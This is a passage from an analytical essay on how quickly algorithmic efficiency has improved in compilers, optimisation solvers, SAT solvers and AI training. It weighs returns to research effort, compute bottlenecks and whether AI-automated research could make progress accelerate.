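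Over the whole period from February 2025 to May 2026, the speedrun time halved about every 14 months, seven times slower than in the first eight months. This is still slightly faster than the halving every 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found for image classification, and much faster than any measured rate for compilers. The speedrun supports the claim that early gains are a poor guide to later ones, but it gives little reason to think that AI training will soon improve as slowly as compilers do.

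### Why the first records fell so fast

Most of the early speedrun gains came from catching up with published work. METR, with the help of an AI coding assistant, sorted the 77 records by where their main idea came from. Contestants imported or adapted the ideas behind all but one of the first 20 records from published work. The exception was Muon, a new procedure for updating the model during training, which AI companies later used in much larger models. Contestants invented the main idea behind a third of the later records. Imported ideas account for a factor of 6.7 in the total speedup of 31, adapted ideas for 3.0 and invented ones for 1.6.

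In a follow-up study, METR (2026) estimated how much human labour the records required. A 1% speedup cost about $200 of a contestant's time before record 19, in January 2025, and has cost about $2,500 since. By this estimate, roughly the first fifth of the labour made training 14 times faster, and the rest made it only 2.3 times faster. The $200 figure understates what the ideas cost, because it leaves out the work of the outside researchers who developed them.

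If the easiest improvements come first, the work needed for each further speedup should have kept rising after January 2025. METR expected that too, but found that a 1% speedup took about as much work when the run lasted three minutes as when it lasted a minute and a half. The estimate is rough because METR interviewed only two contestants and otherwise relied on a language model to judge from the code how long each change had taken. The contestants said that ideas were becoming scarcer but that their own tools and intuition were improving, and these effects may have cancelled out. METR doubts that the work needed would stay level over a wider range. Even so, the speedrun seems to have had one easy period of borrowing followed by harder work of fairly constant difficulty, rather than a steady decline. That fits the argument about careless starting points better than the argument that each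 improvement is harder than the last.

METR also tested AI agents on the speedrun, starting from record 78 and spending up to $10,000 on each run. The two best, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found speedups of about 1.5% and 1%, mostly by adjusting settings. The contest's maintainer thought the human contestants' changes were more likely than the agents' to be useful for other models. This roughly matches the situation Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which AI speeds up one kind of improvement and leaves the others to people. But this is only one task, and METR thinks its agents wasted much of their budget on inefficient experiments.

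### Compilers and self-improving AI

*Why AI may not foom*, an older post on the forum LessWrong, used compilers as evidence about whether an AI could "foom", meaning improve its own design, use the better design to improve itself again, and soon leave people far behind. The post observed that compiler technology had made floating-point programs only about eight times faster, which matches Scott's result. An AI that rewrote its own code to run faster would be doing a compiler's job on itself. If decades of work on compilers yielded a factor of eight, an AI might not get much further that way.

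A reader of the post objected that the comparison was too narrow, because an AI could also choose different algorithms. Recompiling an old Fortran program may make it eight times faster, but a scientist who worked on the same problem decades later would write a different program that could be a thousand times faster.

The main reply to ceiling arguments is that a ceiling applies only while the method stays fixed. Better code can speed up a chip running at 40% of its peak by at most 2.5 times, but a training method that needs a tenth of the operations makes the run ten times faster at the same 40%. Better code could then still make that run up to 2.5 times faster.

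Hans Gundlach used AI tools to estimate the FLOP behind each speedrun record, and reports in *measuring the dark energy of ai progress* (2026) that nearly all of the speedup came from doing fewer operations. Everything else, including fuller use of the chips, contributed a factor of only about 1.1. One reason is that Karpathy's code already used the hardware well. Gundlach estimates that better use of hardware had contributed a factor of about 2.25 between 2019 and 2024, although his data are poor enough that the true gain could be close to nothing or much larger. One would expect a gain of about that size, with little left afterwards, if there is a limit to how fully chips can be used.

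The Yale students' attempt illustrates both sides of the argument. They tried a couple of dozen changes, and most made things worse. A new component had to beat one that other contestants had tuned for months, and djdumpling concluded that the existing recipe was "a tight local optimum" in nearly every direction they had tried. They finally succeeded by adding 36 adjustable numbers, rather than replacing an existing component. These numbers let the model remove redundant information at several stages, which allowed the students to train for 30 fewer steps and saved 0.6 seconds.

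Gundlach accepts that the speedrun will eventually reach a limit, but he thinks the compute and data needed for training could fall by several more orders of magnitude first, at least if researchers are free to make larger changes to the network. He does not calculate where the limit lies.

Byrnes could agree with much of this reply, because his ceiling applies to one way of doing a task on given hardware and data, and he explicitly sets aside shifts to a new paradigm. The disagreement is over how often better methods appear and how much each one improves efficiency. In the speedrun, contestants gained far more from ideas they imported than from ideas they invented, so a field may need a steady supply of new methods from outside to keep getting past its ceilings.

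## The case that fast gains can last for decades

Some fields of computing have kept finding new methods for decades. People who expect AI efficiency to keep rising quickly regard these fields as better precedents than compilers, because a compiler has to keep the programmer's method and can only carry it out with less waste. An algorithm designer can replace the method with any other that solves the same problem, and so can an AI researcher. On this view, the eightfold speedup that Scott measured for floating-point programs shows what recompiling can achieve but is weak evidence about what redesigning algorithms can achieve.

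### Recompiling and redesigning

Simulations of nuclear fusion show how large the difference can be. They follow a plasma, the very hot, electrically charged gas inside a fusion reactor, in small time steps. The simplest programs use an explicit method, which calculates the plasma's next state directly from its present one. With this method, small errors grow out of control unless each step is short enough to follow the fastest waves. In ITER, a large experimental reactor, those waves are up to a million times faster than the events physicists want to study.

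In *Taking on the ITER Challenge, Scientists Look to Innovative Algorithms, Petascale Computers*, Sipics (2006) reports that the mathematician David Keyes proposed getting around this limit with implicit methods. An implicit method solves a set of equations that links the present state to the next one, and it stays stable over much longer time steps. If each step takes a thousand times as much work but the simulation needs only a millionth as many steps, the whole run takes a thousandth of the work.

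No compiler could make this switch, because the two programs take different steps and produce slightly different numbers. The switch is safe only because physicists know that they can ignore the fast waves. A compiler also couldn't make another change Keyes described, using a more accurate formula. To reach an accuracy of one part in ten thousand, a formula whose error shrinks with the square of the distance between grid points needs about 100 points in each direction, while one whose error shrinks with the fourth power needs about 10. In three dimensions, that reduces the total from about a million points to about a thousand, although the resulting equations are harder to solve.

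For ITER these were still plans, but fusion researchers had already made similar gains. Jardin (2003), in *Plasma Science Contribution to the SCaLeS Report*, attributes vast improvements over the previous 30 years to the combination of faster hardware and better algorithms. The full SCaLeS report, the U.S. Department of Energy's *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* (2004), contains a graph of progress in magnetohydrodynamics, the physics of conducting fluids in magnetic fields. The LessWrong reader who answered the compiler analogy with a thousandfold speedup was citing this graph. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, reprints it and interprets it more cautiously, as a sign that software contributed about as much as hardware. Even a thousandfold gain over 30 years is only one doubling every three years, which is much faster than compilers have improved but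 much slower than AI algorithms have.

The first volume of *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* reports a larger gain on a simpler problem, finding the electric potential that a set of charges creates. Suppose a program divides a cube of space into n cells along each side, or n³ cells in all. Standard elimination, the method taught in school for simultaneous equations, takes on the order of n⁷ operations, while the best later methods take about n³. For n = 64, the ratio is 64⁴, or about 17 million. The later methods are faster because the influence of distant charges varies smoothly, so a coarse description of it is enough. The volume puts the gain over four decades at more than a millionfold, roughly what hardware achieved in the same time.

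This kind of redesign also has a limit. A program that calculates a value for each of n³ cells needs at least about n³ operations, so there is little left to gain on a fixed grid. To go further, researchers have to change the grid, using small cells only where the potential changes quickly.

The scientists who produced these figures were asking the government for more simulation funding, so they had a strong incentive to pick impressive examples. Keyes told Sipics that for any simulation field and any starting year, someone could probably make the case that algorithms had outpaced Moore's law. He meant this as praise for algorithms, but it also describes the problem of selecting favorable examples.

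### Grace's survey of six fields

Grace tried to find out whether such gains were common. She collected records of progress in game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research, machine learning, and Boolean satisfiability (SAT) solvers. A SAT solver decides whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula.

Grace could compare programs' times directly where a contest had run them on the same or similar hardware. For chess and Go, she had to estimate how much hardware had contributed and credit the rest to software, which leaves a lot of room for error. One older estimate held that each extra level of search in the tree of possible moves adds 200 points to a chess program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. If that were right, chess software would have hardly improved between 1978 and 1989, which Grace finds implausible.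 Ratings on equal hardware are more reliable, and they put a later version of the program Rybka about 200 points above the version that was the leading program in 2006.

| Field | Progress that Grace found | Share due to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 50 Elo points a year for four decades | about half |
| Go | about one stone of handicap a year for three decades | about half |
| Physics simulation | exponential growth in effective speed | about half |
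| Factoring | 5.5 more digits a year for two decades | unclear |
| SAT competitions, 2007–2011 | best times fell by 12% to 29% a year | nearly all |
| Mixed-integer programming | speed roughly doubled each year | all |

(The SAT range comes from Grace's detailed results. Her summary gives 5% to 15%.)

Grace concludes that algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware. If that percentage compares numbers of doublings, and hardware doubles in speed every two years, then algorithms doubled in efficiency every two to four years. In AI, they have doubled every 8 to 16 months. The survey is therefore better evidence that algorithms can keep improving for decades than that they can keep improving at AI's recent pace.

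Two records in the survey do come close to that pace, one for mixed-integer programming and one for simulations of simple magnetic materials. Grace quotes the second from the U.S. Department of Energy report. Between 1970 and 1995, the algorithms for these simulations became ten million times faster, doubling in speed about every 13 months, while hardware became a thousand times faster.

People tend to write about the algorithms that have improved most, so Grace advises readers to treat many of these estimates as optimistic rather than representative. She trusts competitions more than surveys that someone compiled after seeing the results. For example, SAT solvers improved far more on problems that a researcher had picked to illustrate progress than on the competition problems.

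Machine learning was the disappointing field in the survey. Its gains in percentage accuracy had been shrinking steeply for decades, although progress on some vision tasks had recently sped up. The units may explain part of the apparent slowdown, because an extra percentage point of accuracy can matter more to users above 90% than at 30%. Still, a forecaster who extrapolated these records in 2013 would have expected little from machine learning, whereas AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, later added a note to its summary of the survey that the field had generally seen faster progress as of 2017.

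### Bixby's record

The best evidence for long and rapid progress comes from mixed-integer programming. A company might use it to find the cheapest way to fill its orders, choosing which warehouses to open and how much to ship from each. The amounts shipped can be fractions, but the company can't open part of a warehouse. A problem like this, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, is a mixed-integer program. If every quantity could be a fraction, it would be a linear program.

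A solver usually starts by ignoring the whole-number rule. If the cheapest plan opens 0.4 of a warehouse, the solver splits the problem into one case with the warehouse closed and one with it open, and keeps splitting until it finds the best valid plan. Fifty yes-or-no decisions allow about a quadrillion combinations, so a better way to rule out cases early can save an enormous amount of work.

In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, Bixby tested successive versions of two commercial solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi, on 1,892 real problems he had gathered from universities and industry over 21 years. Hernandez and Brown plotted his results by release date and found that, on fixed hardware, the solvers had become about 500,000 times faster in roughly 20 years. Speed doubled every 13 months, with surprisingly little variation. Moore's law yielded a factor of about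 1,500 over the same period.

Bixby was the chief executive of Gurobi, so he had a commercial interest in showing large gains. But he stopped any run that reached 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours, and recorded that as its time. If an old solver needed 30 million seconds for a problem and a new one took 30, the true gain would be a millionfold, but the recorded gain would be only a thousandfold. Hernandez and Brown conclude that the limit makes the overall figure conservative, though they expect the figure to depend a good deal on the limit chosen.

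The factor of 500,000 is also hard to take literally. Hernandez and Brown say it is based on the total time for all 1,892 problems. But even if the oldest solver had hit the time limit on every problem, the newest would have had to solve them all in under two minutes to be 500,000 times faster. The figure more likely comes from multiplying the average speedups between successive versions. This is a reasonable way to estimate a trend, but it does not directly compare the newest solver with the oldest.

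The choice of problems may also have raised the rate. Grace describes an earlier version of the test, in which Bixby started with a library of 2,791 problems and removed duplicates, a few problems he considered too hard and many he considered too easy. If harder problems gain more from better solvers, as they did in the SAT competitions, leaving out the easy ones makes progress look faster. Hernandez and Brown knew of no related field where more progress had been measured over those years, so the record is closer to a best case than a typical one.

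### Whether the pace lasted

Linear programming had a similar run, which then ended abruptly. Slides from Gurobi (2017) give solution times for one production-planning model with about 1.6 million variables. The 1997 version of CPLEX solved it in an hour and a half, and the 2003 version in 59 seconds. The total speedup by 2003 was 43,500-fold, which implies that the model originally took about 30 days to solve. Grace discusses what appears to be the same model and dates the start of the comparison to 1988. From then, the solving speed grew by a factor of 2.0 a year until 1997 and 2.1 a year from 1997 to 2003.

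A forecaster in 2003 would have had 15 years of steady annual doubling to extrapolate. Yet the same slides describe little progress in linear programming algorithms since 2004. Grace found the same break in other data from Bixby, in which algorithms sped up one class of linear programs 3,300-fold before 2004 and hardly at all afterward. The production-planning model was probably chosen for its large speedup, which would make its annual rate unrepresentative. But the halt is harder to dismiss, because a company that sells solvers reported it and would presumably rather have reported progress.

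Why progress halted is less clear. According to the slides, practitioners now regard linear programming as solved, and its speed is the bottleneck in only about 2% of mixed-integer problems. Researchers may have run out of ideas, or they may have had less reason to look for them. But the slides also call for more research, because some industrial problems, such as power-industry auctions, still take too long to solve.

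Progress in mixed-integer programming continued after 2004, and Bixby's record shows no comparable break. Grace also reports Gurobi's internal tests, in which the company's solver improved less per month between October 2009 and April 2010 than in the five months before. This may be a sign of slower gains, but two short intervals are not enough to establish a slowdown.

SAT solvers were still improving in Grace's latest data. On industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in successive competitions, the best times fell by 13% a year between 2007 and 2009 and by 36% a year between 2009 and 2011. The organizers changed the computers in 2011, but Grace doubts that this explains the whole difference. Over the full four years, the rate was equivalent to speed doubling roughly every 3.3 years.

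Progress on individual SAT problems was very different. João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, compared solvers from different years on nine problems. The table gives their times in seconds for five of them.

| Problem | 1994 solver | 1996 solver | 2003 solver (Chaff) | 2008 solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bf1355-638 | 311 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| design_1 | over 1,800 | 34.6 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| fifo8_300 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | 349 | 39 |
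| w08_15 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | 72 |
| 9pipe_9_ooo | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 | over 1,800 |

The time needed to solve the problem in the top row fell by a factor of about 15,000 in two years, yet the 2008 solver was no faster on it than the 1996 one. Newer solvers could, however, solve problems that had defeated the older ones, so results on that problem alone would miss the progress made after 1996. Marques-Silva chose these examples, and it is unclear whether he ran every solver on the same computer, but the competition results are consistent with them. Performance improved by 9% a year on problems that had taken less than a second, and by 24% a year on problems that had taken more than 100 seconds. Grace points out that if performance improves faster on harder problems, progress on any one problem should slow as it becomes easier.

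Hernandez and Brown attribute the smoothness of Bixby's trend partly to the mix of easy and hard problems in his benchmark. If progress on each problem comes in a burst, and the bursts come at different times, the average can rise steadily for as long as some problems remain hard.

### How often algorithms improve

In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors in many areas. Its evidence came from linear solvers alone. Sherry and Thompson (2021) studied a broader sample in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to trace 113 algorithm families, each of which consists of all the methods for one problem, such as sorting.

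Sherry and Thompson counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it made the worst-case number of operations grow more slowly with the problem size, n. They would count a step from n² to n log n, for example, but not a doubling of speed alone. They then calculated the average yearly improvement of each algorithm family and compared it with that of hardware.

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
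|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 18% | 6% |
| One million | 30% | 15% |
| One billion | 43% | 28% |

Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year on average. Those largest gains usually came when someone found a practical method for a problem that had previously required a number of operations that grew exponentially with the size of the problem.

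These averages don't show when progress happened, just as Proebsting's law doesn't for compilers. One of the transformed families arranges data in a search tree so that a program can look up items as quickly as possible. The obvious method takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth published a method whose running time grows as a fixed power of n, the number of items, and two other researchers reduced this to n log n the same year. Half a century later, nobody had improved on that rate for the exact problem. The average family has had only 1.44 improvements since its first algorithm, so most families have one or two jumps rather than a trend to extrapolate.

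Progress on these problems has also slowed. In the 1970s researchers improved 34% of the algorithm families known by then, and the share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson are unsure why. Some algorithms may already be the best possible, the easy discoveries may have been made, or researchers may have turned to approximate methods.

Sherry and Thompson checked whether their measure exaggerates progress, since a method with a better growth rate may need many more operations at each step. In the 65% of families for which they could count the steps, this made almost no difference. The exceptions include some of the fastest known methods for multiplying large tables of numbers, which have so much overhead that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has ever used them.

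A worst-case measure can also miss practical progress, which is a more serious problem for the comparison with AI. No known method solves every mixed-integer program quickly, so a worst-case measure would miss most of the progress Bixby measured on real problems. The sample also excludes approximate methods, such as neural network training. The finding that nearly half of all algorithm families have not improved therefore can't be used to estimate the chance that AI progress will stop, though it does show how unusual the standard examples of rapid progress are.

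### Why some fields kept improving

The clearest reason for efficiency gains to end is that algorithms have reached a proven minimum. Sorting a list by comparing items takes at least on the order of n log n comparisons in the worst case, and well-known methods already achieve this. No one has proved a useful minimum for training a language model, so large gains may remain, but the lack of a proof is not evidence that they do.

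Fields with long records also had a supply of problems that were still hard. This matters for interpreting AI measurements because the AlexNet result follows a single fixed target, which makes it more like one row of the SAT table than Bixby's collection. Gains on an old target could stop while researchers continue to make rapid progress on harder ones, and progress on the old target would then be a misleading guide to the field.

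Fast gains probably also last longer when a system has many parts that people can improve separately. A textbook algorithm often consists of one central idea, so there is little left to improve once someone has found the best version. A commercial solver combines many techniques, so progress can continue even if one of them stops improving. The variety of successful changes in the NanoGPT speedrun suggests that AI training is closer to the solver.

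None of this would have helped a forecaster much in 2003, when linear programming had paying customers and large unsolved problems, and its efficiency had doubled every year for 15 years. The rates are another reason for caution. The fastest long runs in these records, in mixed-integer programming and the simulation of magnetic materials, doubled efficiency about every 13 months for 20 to 25 years, and both drew attention because they were so fast. If language models kept doubling in efficiency every 8 months for two decades, they would sustain that speed for longer than any field in these records.

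## The case that progress depends on research effort and computing power

Bixby's record and the compiler tests show how fast software improved, but not how many people worked on it or how much they spent. Suppose two fields have both doubled their efficiency every year for a decade, one with a steady staff of 50 researchers and the other by doubling its staff each year. Their graphs of efficiency against time would look identical, but only the second field would have an obvious reason to slow down if staff numbers stopped growing. On this third view, a past rate of improvement is a poor guide to the future unless we also know the staff and spending behind it.

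The best-known evidence comes from computer chips. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) found that sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor density, came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The doubling stayed on schedule because the industry kept adding researchers. Research productivity, meaning the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, fell by a factor of more than 18.

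### What r measures

Economists often describe this pattern with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ / A^β

Here A is efficiency, E is the current year's research effort, and θ sets the scale. The exponent β describes how much harder further gains become as efficiency rises. The exponent λ describes how well research divides among more people. If λ is below 1, twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress in a year, perhaps because some duplicate each other's work. The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/β. When λ is 1, this gives the earlier rule that doubling cumulative effort multiplies efficiency by 2^r.

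If r = 1, efficiency rises in proportion to cumulative effort, so cumulative effort that grows 2.3-fold a year would raise efficiency about 4,100-fold in a decade. OpenAI's staff has grown at about that rate since late 2022, according to figures in Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

Now suppose that a field has accumulated ten years' worth of effort at its present size and stops growing. The next year adds a tenth to the total, so efficiency grows by 10%. Ten years later, another year adds only a twentieth, so efficiency grows by 5%. Over the decade, efficiency doubles. Although r is the same in both cases, the ten-year gains differ by a factor of about 2,000.

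No lab can hire at the faster pace for long. One that started with 1,000 researchers would need about four million after ten years.

Research productivity can fall even when r is high. Over four decades of Moore's law, the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while transistor density doubled about 20 times, which implies an r of nearly 5. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports that Bloom and his colleagues found an r of only about 0.32 for the US economy as a whole. At that value, doubling cumulative research raises productivity by about 25%.

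### Whether compiler research stood still

Compilers may have improved slowly because extra research achieved little, or because the amount of research hardly grew. The tests by Scott, Makarow and Kapoulkine can't distinguish between these explanations, because none of them includes figures on the number of researchers or spending.

If the same number of people had worked on compilers every year since 1955, another year of work in 2005 would have added only 2% to the total. An r of 0.5 would then produce the improvement of about 1% a year that the GCC and Clang tests suggest. If cumulative effort had instead been growing by 7% a year, roughly as fast as the research effort behind Moore's law, an r of about 0.15 would produce the same improvement.

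If research effort on compilers was flat, their history mainly shows what happens when a field stops growing, whereas AI research is growing very fast. If effort grew and achieved little, more research could not keep progress in compilers going. Effort probably did grow, because the first FORTRAN compiler took only about 18 person-years and later decades had many competing compilers under continuous development. But this evidence doesn't give a growth rate, which is needed to estimate r for compilers.

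Good records of research effort are scarce for other technologies too. Bloom and his colleagues wanted to study the falling price of light, but they did not know how to count all the relevant research on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. They admitted, in a passage Erdil and colleagues quote, that they reported only the cases in which they felt most confident. The fields with estimates of r are therefore not a random sample.

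### Estimates for AI and other software

The most detailed software data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how much each update improves its playing strength, and Epoch AI converted those improvements into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of tests the project ran on proposed changes. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could plausibly be a little above 1. The number of tests arguably measures computing power as much as human work.

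Epoch AI also estimated r for image recognition, SAT solvers, linear programming and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. All four central estimates exceeded 1, but none was significantly above 1. For each field, the researchers had a single average rate of improvement and a count of the authors who published relevant papers. Epoch AI puts more weight on the chess result.

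Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), compare efficiency gains across AI with the growth in research effort. They settle on efficiency doubling every 6 months, a compromise between Ho and colleagues' estimate of 8 months for training language models and an informal estimate of about 4 months for the cost of running them. The 8-month figure leaves out improvements made after the main training run, while the 4-month figure includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They conclude that efficiency has probably grown faster than research effort, which puts r above 1.

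Tadepalli collects these and other estimates, including two from 2025 that analyse some of the same fields. One is by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and the other is from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | US economy | 0.32 | not given |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
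| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Forethought | Several AI fields | not given | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The software estimates are all well above the figure for the US economy, and most of their ranges include 1. They also depend heavily on who counts as a researcher. Tadepalli divides the logarithm of yearly efficiency growth (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of yearly staff growth at the leading labs (about 2.4-fold), which gives his r of 1.07. He also reports that research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year. With that figure, r would be about 4.4, close to the value for Moore's law. Neither count is obviously right. The leading labs started small,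 so their staff grew very fast, but they also used ideas from a much larger research community.

If research effort drives progress, an equation that includes effort should fit the data better than one that leaves it out. Erdil and colleagues find that it often does not, whichever measure of effort they try. This may be because effort and efficiency both usually grow fairly steadily, so a model in which efficiency depends on effort fits about as well as one in which it simply rises with time. It is hard to doubt that effort matters, but these data do little to establish how much. A real test would need a field whose research effort had suddenly jumped or collapsed.

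### Computing power as a research input

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and the rest to final training runs. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similar rates, possibly because faster machines let researchers try more complex algorithms. If so, some of the progress attributed to researchers in estimates of r came from faster hardware.

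Ho and Whitfill give computing power about two-thirds of the weight in research effort and staff about one-third. At AI labs, spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, so combined effort grew about 3.2-fold. If efficiency tripled each year, r is a little under 1. But if a lab doubled its staff without buying more chips, combined effort would rise by only 26% and efficiency by about 25%, so the effective r for a change in staff alone is about 0.3.

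This calculation assumes that researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips, for example by planning experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to measure how far they can, using the usual measure, the elasticity of substitution. A value above 1 means that either input can largely replace the other, while a value of 0 means that research needs them in fixed proportions. Tadepalli reports that the estimate was 2.58 when Whitfill and Wu counted all research computing and −0.10, effectively zero, when they counted only experiments at the scale of the largest models. So extra researchers could be a good substitute for chips or almost no substitute, depending on whether ideas have to be tested at full scale.

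Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what would happen if computing power were the only research input that mattered, by replacing research effort in Jones's equation with the computing power available for experiments. After a short adjustment, efficiency grows r times as fast as that computing power. The task length that AI systems can handle, which METR calls the time horizon, depends on training compute multiplied by efficiency. If computing power for experiments and for training grow together, the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of total computing power.

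A forecaster can use this result without knowing r, because past growth already reflects it. Suppose efficiency has tripled each year while computing power has quadrupled. If computing power then only doubles each year, its logarithmic growth rate halves, and efficiency grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, a year. Over a decade, efficiency grows 243-fold instead of 59,000-fold, even though research is no less productive.

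Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. AI systems that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate would then arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend implies. For an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

Whitfill and colleagues checked part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The language models within each family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, the time horizon rose roughly as the model predicts, though it levelled off somewhat among the largest language models. Most of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks rather than measured directly.

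The check supports the link between training compute and capability, but it does not test the assumption that experiments alone drive algorithmic progress, which Whitfill and colleagues call contestable. They also show that adding human researchers to the model would not change the forecast if hiring slowed along with spending on chips. Hiring plausibly would slow too, because both depend on the same budgets.

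### AI systems as researchers

A lab that can't hire four million researchers might use AI systems to do the research instead. This could offset diminishing returns because efficiency gains would also increase research effort. If each AI system needs half as much computing power, the lab can run twice as many on the same chips.

Epoch AI explains that if AI systems do all the research, the number of chips stays fixed, and experiments are never a bottleneck, whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether r is above or below 1. With r = 1.2, each doubling of cumulative effort makes the systems 2.3 times as efficient, so they do 2.3 times as much research per day. The next doubling requires twice as much work but takes only 87% as long, so progress accelerates. With r = 0.8, efficiency rises only 1.7-fold, the next doubling takes 15% longer, and progress slows. With r = 1, efficiency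 grows at a constant exponential rate. Under full automation, flat staffing and a fixed stock of chips would therefore no longer imply the slowdown from 10% to 5% growth.

Forethought uses the term "software intelligence explosion" for AI progress that accelerates without additional hardware. Eth and Davidson think this is plausible, partly because labs could soon run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. They accept that a fixed supply of chips would limit experiments, but point out that better algorithms have also reduced the computing power experiments need.

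Tadepalli objects that this standard model treats many weak researchers as equivalent to one excellent researcher. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's early GPT models. His own model therefore separates efficiency from capability. Efficiency is the amount of work AI systems do per unit of computing power on tasks they can already perform, and capability is the share of research tasks they can perform at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress, and if only capability improves, labs have to spread the same computing power over more tasks.

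Progress accelerates in Tadepalli's model only if the returns on efficiency and capability are both above 1. His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (range 0.60 to 8.22). When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. He warns against reading that 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion.

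The capability estimate is particularly fragile. To convert METR's time horizons into a share of research tasks, Tadepalli needs to know how much research time goes into long tasks. His main estimate comes from only 15 tasks of more than four hours in METR's test suite. Even so, efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the draws, and uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving mattered more than all the other inputs combined. The four estimates he used for that rate ranged from about 9% to more than threefold a year. The model also omits experiments' need for computing power, which could prevent acceleration even if both returns were above 1.

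Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much a better AI model speeds up research on the next one. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Raising the index by one point takes about 15% more effective compute. They assume that research effort and efficiency have both been tripling each year, which makes r equal to 1. A 15% gain in algorithmic efficiency then takes about 15% more research effort. AI progress can therefore accelerate without more staff or chips only if each one-point improvement raises research effort by at least 15%.

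Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. A rate of 15% per point would have required more than a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

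The true figure for this period may well be lower than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff exaggerated their productivity gains, and faster engineering does not speed up every part of research. The survey was also about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each additional point seems to be growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had risen 100-fold in six months.

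The 15% threshold is no more certain. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho guesses that efficiency has been growing about tenfold a year, rather than threefold, once improvements made after the main training run are included. If research effort still tripled each year, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, which the estimate of 9% would exceed. But Ho argues that existing estimates of r are too high, because part of the measured improvement came from larger training runs rather than from research. Correcting for this would raise the threshold again, and he does not conclude that an explosion is likely.

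Even below the threshold, AI systems add to research effort and can help keep efficiency growing quickly while labs expand. But if labs kept the same staff and number of chips, efficiency growth would gradually slow. How much AI can add also depends on whether it keeps finding improvements as labs spend more on it. Cunningham and colleagues report that in METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, the agents' gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than the gains from paying people.

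## How fast AI training efficiency has improved

Whether the returns to AI research effort are closer to 1 or to 2 depends largely on whether training efficiency has grown threefold or tenfold a year. Published estimates support both figures and range from 1.7-fold to about 60-fold a year. Much of the spread arises because researchers measured different things, so anyone extrapolating one of these rates needs to know what was measured.

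### The AlexNet measurement

The 44-fold gain on AlexNet is the oldest figure and still the most direct, because Hernandez and Brown ran most of the training themselves, using public versions of well-known image classifiers. For each network, they multiplied the FLOP needed to process one photograph by the number of photographs in one pass through the data and by the number of passes the network took to match AlexNet.

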